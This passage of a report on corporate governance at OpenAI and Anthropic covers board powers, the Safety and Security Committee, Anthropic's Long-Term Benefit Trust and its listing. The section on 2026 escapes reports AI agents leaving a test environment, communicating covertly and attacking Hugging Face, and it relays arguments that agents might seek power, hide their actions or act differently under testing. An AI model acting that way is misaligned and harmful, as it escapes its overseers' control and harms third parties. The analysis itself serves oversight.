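4. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or, with narrow exceptions, create other shares that can vote on directors.

The Foundation can also remove OpenAI Group's directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) calls the Foundation's power to appoint directors "sole" but not its power to remove them, which leaves open whether other shareholders can remove them too.

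Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so if the Foundation voted on replacing that board, most of its directors would be voting on themselves. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need at least four of the nine to join them to reach a majority of six. The overlap helps the Foundation's directors see how the business runs, but the nonprofit seems unlikely to overrule a decision that the same people have just made for the company.

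Bonta and Jennings attached conditions meant to make up for some of this. California required that most of OpenAI Group's directors be neither employees nor managers and have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". OpenAI Group's board decides which directors meet this test. Altman is the only executive among its nine members, so the board easily meets the employment requirement. But if every tie on Not For Private Gain's list disqualified a director, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman would count as independent. The coalition could not find a public list of the directors whom the board considers independent.

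The California Attorney General's memorandum also requires OpenAI Group's directors to decide safety and security questions on the mission alone, disregarding what shareholders stand to gain or lose. This is much stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, and it gives directors a legal justification for voting for an expensive delay. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which questions are about safety, and OpenAI has not published its definition. For example, a decision to release a model in time to beat a competitor could be described as a safety decision or a commercial one.

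Both states also wanted the Foundation to have, within a year, at least one director besides the SSC's chair who served only on its board. Vélez and Vince joined both boards, so they did not count. Christiano's appointment met this request about seven weeks before the deadline.

California can take disputes over the agreement to a court in San Francisco, and its attorney general must get 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duties, although OpenAI Group's compliance officer helps provide it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) found the result substantially better than the original plan but still contrary to the charity's mission. The coalition has since asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers would survive a stock market listing.

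### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up the SSC in May 2024, shortly after the two leaders of its team on controlling very advanced AI resigned. The committee was not independent at first, because its members included Altman, along with Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman. The Bradford Era's *CMU director Zico Kolter joins OpenAI board focused on safety* (2024) noted criticism that most of the members were OpenAI staff. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Nakasone joined the committee in June and Kolter in August. Kolter was then the only AI researcher on the board.

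In September 2024, after a 90-day review, the committee recommended that it become an independent oversight body. Altman and Taylor left, and Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Peters reported in The Verge that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases and that it could delay a launch over safety concerns. Christiano joined in September 2026. No other membership change is publicly known. Of the five members, only D'Angelo appears on Not For Private Gain's list of business ties.

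The attorneys general turned a company policy into a commitment to two states. Under California's memorandum, the SSC can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also provides for a contract, which is not public, that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security.

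As chair of the SSC, Kolter must sit on the Foundation's board and may not be a director of OpenAI Group. He can attend all of OpenAI Group's board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors, so he hears what the business is planning without owing any duty to its shareholders. But he has no vote on OpenAI Group's board, which supervises Altman.

The committee has used its power at least twice. In late 2025, Kolter would not tell the Associated Press whether it had ever held up a release. In May 2026, he testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to Lopatto and Field's courtroom reporting in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. He added that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back.

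This is the best evidence that the SSC does more than approve what management brings to it, but it is thin. Kolter did not name the models or the risks, or say how long the delays lasted. Because management accepted each delay, nobody knows what would happen if Altman objected to one that cost the company a lot of money.

The SSC also depends on the people it oversees. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but they work for the business. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee, whose members are all part-time directors. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and those it has announced work mainly on grants and general operations.

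### The 2026 escapes

The committee's hardest known test came in the summer of 2026. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain pieced together the sequence from OpenAI's technical report and other accounts:

- **May 12:** AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began communicating on an improvised message board. Some staff noticed that month but did not understand what it meant.
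- **June 27:** OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- **July 4:** The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations on July 7.
- **Mid-July:** About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face and carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, before OpenAI had realized that its own models were responsible.

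Somebody could have stopped the tests at several points in these two months. The people known to have made the decisions at those points were employees. There is no public evidence that they told the SSC before the attack, so the committee may never have had the chance to act.

It is also unclear whether the committee could have stopped the tests if it had known about them. Its best-documented power is over releases, which account for all its known delays, and OpenAI had not released the models involved. But California's memorandum gives it oversight of model "development" as well as deployment, and restarting a cyber evaluation after agents have crashed a server sounds like an action relating to safety and security. If so, the committee could have refused to allow the restart, though the answer may depend on the unpublished contract.

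After the attack, OpenAI (2026) said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". It later brought in two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26. The committee is not known to have published findings of its own.

OpenAI also paused some AI training for two weeks and introduced security measures that would add about 20 percent to the computing needed for parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack alone. It has not said whether the SSC asked for the pause, so the pause can't be counted as a third use of the committee's power.

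The committee faced another decision over the release of Astra, OpenAI's next major model. OpenAI had determined that Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, did not yet set out safeguards for that level. OpenAI released Astra in early September anyway, with protections that Not For Private Gain described as improvised. If the SSC's approval right works as the memorandum describes, the committee must have cleared Astra or at least chosen not to block it, and it has not explained why.

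Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by September 9, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Ukrainian in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about Kolter's view of the company's safety practices. Confidentiality is normal for directors, and he may have been forceful in private, but outsiders had no way to tell.

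### What the directors have said about AI risk

Kolter takes a broad view of the committee's job. "Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here," he said in an interview that Fortune (2025) carried. The committee also deals with the ordinary safety and security problems of widely used AI systems, such as chatbots that harm people's mental health.

Nakasone approaches AI mainly as a security problem. In 2023, while running the NSA, he set up a center to protect American AI systems from theft and attack by foreign powers. Summers was mainly interested in AI's economic effects, and compared its potential importance to that of the Industrial Revolution. When he joined the board, he said OpenAI should be ready to cooperate with the government on regulation and national security.

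Taylor testified in May 2026 that OpenAI Group "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety researchers, and the Foundation does not employ any to study models. Still, this is an odd description from the chair of both boards, since the Foundation's SSC has final authority over safety.

D'Angelo has said little about the dangers of AI. When he joined the board in 2018, he said that work toward general AI "with safety in mind" was important and underappreciated. In January 2023 he told Forbes that there was no outcome in which OpenAI became one of the five big technology companies, but investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026.

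Christiano is much more worried than his colleagues have been in public. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He had also been a trustee at Anthropic. On the day of his appointment, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, and stressed that these were rough personal estimates.

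He argues that AI may soon be able to do all of the work of AI research, and that each improvement would then produce more and better AI researchers. He thinks this could bring more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made in nearly a decade. Companies also train their agents to earn as much reward as they can, which he argues could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thinks recent incidents show that this is more than a theoretical possibility. Companies could reduce the risk by slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about their safeguards, but he believes getting it to an acceptable level would take coordination between governments.

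Christiano wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that people should judge the company by results they can verify. The OpenAI Foundation welcomed him as an independent voice who would challenge prevailing assumptions. Like Kolter, he is a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. He also kept his post as a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models.

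Some AI safety researchers were unhappy about Christiano's appointment. In the comments on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, the copy of his statement on the forum LessWrong, one person argued that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave with less integrity. Others thought his seat was defensible and trusted him to resign publicly if the committee proved powerless. Several asked about the agreement he had signed on leaving OpenAI in 2021, which barred former employees from criticizing the company. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and had never discussed it publicly. He also said he owns no OpenAI equity.

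## Who chooses Anthropic's outside directors, and how much power do they have?

Christiano had already helped to oversee Anthropic, a main rival of OpenAI, as one of the first five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. Since the company listed on the stock market in November 2026, its seven co-founders have had enough votes to choose the other three.

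### How the Trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its mission against profit. In its description of the Trust, Anthropic argued that this freedom was not enough, because shareholders alone would still choose the directors. It therefore created a shareholder with no interest in profit:

1. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.
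2. Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic. The company's descriptions of this rule mention only trustees, not the directors they elect.
3. The Trust owns the only Class T share. The share has no economic value, but it gives the Trust the right to elect and remove a majority of the board.
4. The company must warn the Trust before taking certain major steps. The forum writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model as an example.
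5. The trustees also advise the board and management on AI's benefits and risks.

The Trust has no known veto over a model's release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the Trust as able to stop company decisions. But in loops' reading of the charter from before the listing, the trustees get only a warning and must then act through directors. A trustee who thought a model was too dangerous would have to persuade the directors or replace them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself.

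The Trust is a "purpose trust", which serves a stated goal instead of particular beneficiaries, so there are no beneficiaries to sue the trustees if they ignore that goal. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company can sue them, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Some critics saw this as a way for investors to pressure the trustees. It may be an ordinary feature of Delaware law that matters only if trustees break the rules, but both the company and its shareholders have money at stake.

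### Who the trustees have been

| Trustee | Background | On the Trust | Why they left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organization | 2023 to December 2023 | To avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | 2023 to April 2024 | Took a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 to January 2026 | No specific reason known |
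| Zach Robinson | Leader of effective altruism organizations | 2023 to January 2026 | No specific reason known |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | From 2023 | Still serving, as chair |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | From June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January to August 2026 | Became an Anthropic executive |
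| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | From July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | From October 2026 | Still serving |

The Trust has five seats, but the dates above suggest that it has not had five members since Matheny left in December 2023. It had only three for more than a year after Christiano left, and again for most of the time between January and October 2026. The seat Cuéllar gave up was still open when Kahn (2026) reported the latest appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

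Cuéllar's exit raises a harder question about independence, because he spent about seven months overseeing the company and then became its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments. In *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, Constantin (2026) linked his hiring to the company's disputes with the Trump administration. Anthropic said that he had stepped down from the Trust to take the job and that the trustees would choose his successor in the normal way.

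There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. But the ban on equity is meant to keep trustees from gaining financially when Anthropic does well, and a trustee who might later work there could still have a financial incentive to stay on good terms with management. Anthropic is not known to require a waiting period between serving as a trustee and working for the company.

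### Who the directors have been

Under the original plan, the Trust would gain power over the board gradually, electing one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Each increase would come after a certain amount of time or when Anthropic had raised enough money. In any case, Anthropic promised the Trust a majority within four years, by 2027. The board later grew to seven, so a majority became four.

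| Director | Background | On the board | Who elected them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive | From 2021 | Common shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei | Co-founder and president; chairs the board | From 2021 | Common shareholders |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy | Until May 2024 | Shareholders, not the Trust |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at Spark Capital, a venture capital firm | From 2023 | Investors holding preferred shares |
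| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the data company Confluent | May 2024 to May 2026 | The Trust |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | From May 2025 | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and Trump White House official | From February 2026 | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Physician and chief executive of the drug company Novartis | From April 2026 | The Trust |

Anthropic did not mention the Trust when it announced Liddell's appointment. But when Narasimhan joined, Anthropic said that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board. The board had seven directors, so this is true only if the Trust also chose Liddell.

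Directors chosen by the Trust became a majority of the board about a year before the four-year limit, but the complaint that the Trust was slow still has some merit. It did not elect its first director until 2024 and took another year to elect a second. Anthropic raised money very quickly in those years, so the Trust may have been entitled to more seats well before it filled them. The trustees may simply have wanted to find the right people, but their right to elect directors had no effect on the board while those seats were empty.

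The Trust-elected majority lasted only about a month. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and loops presumes the reason was a conflict of interest. That left six directors, three of whom the Trust had elected (Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan). The other three were the Amodeis and Razavi, so a vote that split along these lines would be tied.

According to loops, the charter let the chief executive break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei's side would therefore win a tied vote on an ordinary question, such as whether to approve a large contract. If the vote were on dismissing Amodei, he would probably have a conflict and be unable to break the tie. But a three-three split would still leave him in his job, because removing him would take a majority.

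The Trust could end this problem at any time by electing a fourth director. It had not done so by October 7, when loops urged it to hurry, and no successor to Kreps is publicly known. Anthropic's promise that the Trust elects a majority therefore refers to the board's seats, not to the directors now serving. The company worded this carefully in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, which states that the Trust's directors will be a majority of the "authorized members" of the board.

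Directors do not have to vote in blocs. Hastings or Liddell might agree with the Amodeis on most questions, and Razavi might side with the Trust's directors on some. The count matters mainly in a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023, when a single vote decided whether the chief executive stayed.

### What changed with the listing

Anthropic filed publicly for the listing on October 26, 2026. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, and the offering closed on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026). Investors paid about $93.5 billion for shares in the public offering. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid another $26 billion for Class N shares, which normally have no vote.

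Public investors hold Class A shares, with one vote each, but they cannot outvote the founders. Just before the listing, Anthropic created a single Class F share for a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. The share has no economic value but carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters that go to shareholders. Anthropic warned in the filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

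The Class F vote covers the election of every director the Trust does not choose. Before the listing, investors with preferred shares were guaranteed a seat, which Razavi held. Now the co-founders can decide who fills that seat and the two held by the Amodeis. The Trust has kept its four seats.

Lichtenberg described several rules for the Class F share. Issuing more stock cannot dilute it, and the co-founders keep their say even if they give away nearly all of their own shares (each has pledged to give away 80 percent). If most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven co-founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

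The founders' control could last for decades, but it depends on their staying involved. The Class T share has no such limit. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and that the Trust will run it after that.

When the Class F share ends, Anthropic will also divide its directors into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to Reuters reporting carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Companies have long used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board in one election. Staggered terms would also make it harder for shareholders to punish directors for putting safety ahead of profit.

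### Controlled-company status and committees

Because the Trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a controlled company, as SpaceX does. This exempts Anthropic from Nasdaq's rule on nominations, and it used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. The Trust exists to make the board more independent of management, but its power over board elections also made it legal for the company to involve management in choosing directors.

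The nominating committee probably has little effect on who joins Anthropic's board, because the Trust elects its own directors whatever the committee recommends and the co-founders can decide the other seats. But nominating committees at many companies also suggest who should sit on the board's other committees. If Anthropic's does the same, the company's president could influence which outsiders oversee safety.

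Hastings is the lead independent director. At most companies where an executive chairs the board, the person in this role runs the outside directors' meetings without management and passes their concerns on to the chief executive. The job could matter a lot at Anthropic, where the chair and the chief executive are brother and sister.

The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. Both joined the board through the Trust and neither works for Anthropic, so the committee is more independent than OpenAI's was when Altman sat on it. But it had only two members in October, and neither is an AI researcher. KSL reported no power for the committee to halt a release.

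### Can shareholders overrule the Trust?

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment in 2023 and, in case it didn't work, included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained seats, because Anthropic expected to need fewer changes as it gained experience and expected the stakes to be higher by then.

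Critics answered that investors could use the same provisions to remove trustees who cost them money. Anthropic had not published the percentages, so outsiders could not tell how likely this was. A few large investors might have held enough shares, or the threshold might have been too high to reach without the founders' support. Fortune (2026) reported in June on an academic paper that described Anthropic's structure as better than OpenAI's but drew attention to this "kill switch".

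The charter did not resolve the question. loops found a procedure for converting the Class T share into ordinary stock, but it required the Trust's consent. Any way of overriding the trustees therefore had to be in the Trust's own agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement, which might have restricted whom the Trust could elect, was not public either. loops called on Anthropic to publish both and thought the listing might lead it to do so.

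*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described Anthropic's governance as weak, opaque and open to influence from investors. The filing weakens the claim about investors, because Class A holders have at most 49.9 percent of the general vote and the large technology companies mostly hold non-voting shares. A single investor who disliked the Trust's choices would be unlikely to force a change.

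But the founders may now be able to bypass the Trust. Anthropic created Class E shares for employees other than the co-founders, with votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If he is right, the outcome of a dispute between the trustees and Dario Amodei would depend partly on the staff. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the employees sided with the chief executive against the directors, although they had no vote.

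There is a good argument for some kind of override, because the trustees choose their own successors and nobody could otherwise correct a Trust that had become careless or lost sight of its purpose. But the people most likely to use this override include the executives the Trust is supposed to check. In the filing, as quoted by KSL, Anthropic defended its plans for the possible end of special share classes as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

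Some shareholders have the opposite complaint. Kahn reported that critics thought the founders' votes and the Trust together would leave public investors with little say over strategy, and the filing confirmed that they would. People who want Anthropic to be able to give up revenue for safety may see this as an advantage, but it also means that public shareholders can do little if the founders and trustees are both wrong.

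### Do the trustees and directors know enough about AI safety?

Anthropic wrote in its filing that it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current trustees have expertise in most of these areas. Fontaine works on national security, Bernanke ran a central bank, and Shah leads a global health organization. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defense and technology.

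None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, and the Trust has lacked an AI safety specialist since Christiano left in April 2024. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) notes that critics still questioned the structure when Bernanke joined.

The Trust's choices of directors are open to the same criticism, since all four have been senior business executives. Anthropic answers that experience in other fields carries over. When Narasimhan joined, Daniela Amodei said that he had overseen more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry, and compared this with getting powerful AI to people safely. She praised Bernanke's experience of economic crises and Stubbs's willingness to follow evidence against the prevailing view.

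The comparison with medicine is partly apt, because the head of a drug company knows what it is like to delay a valuable product over inadequate safety data. But Narasimhan had outside regulators who could refuse to approve a drug, and testing methods established over decades. Anthropic's directors have to judge systems that may behave differently when they detect a test, and the directors depend on the company's staff to explain the results. A director with a background in AI research would be better able to notice what is missing from a briefing.

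### What they have said about AI risk

Most public remarks about AI risk by Anthropic's outside directors and trustees appear in the company's own announcements, which are short and friendly. Bernanke said that AI's potential is enormous "and so is the range of outcomes", and that the results will depend partly on the institutions people build around it (Anthropic 2026). He hoped the Trust would help make the long-run benefits far outweigh the risks.

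Cuéllar was more political. When he took his executive job, he said that today's choices could lead to either extraordinary benefits or "enormous risk and growing inequality", and argued that democracies must set the terms for AI's development. Stubbs told Kahn's magazine in a statement that he uses AI in his research every day and has faced hard questions about it as a teacher. He has also written about how difficult it is to reproduce research when a model gives different answers to the same question.

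The directors have mostly stressed the benefits of AI. Narasimhan spoke about better medicines and said that Anthropic "is setting the standard" for developing AI to benefit humanity. When Hastings joined in 2025, he acknowledged economic, social and safety challenges but said he believed in the company's approach. Christiano has given a probability of catastrophe since joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, but none of Anthropic's outside directors or current trustees is known to have done so.

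The board's most formal statement on the subject is the stock market filing, because US law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign one. Lichtenberg quoted its warning to investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz objected that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated the problem of keeping AI under control as fairly ordinary, and played down how much Anthropic would be willing to give up for safety.
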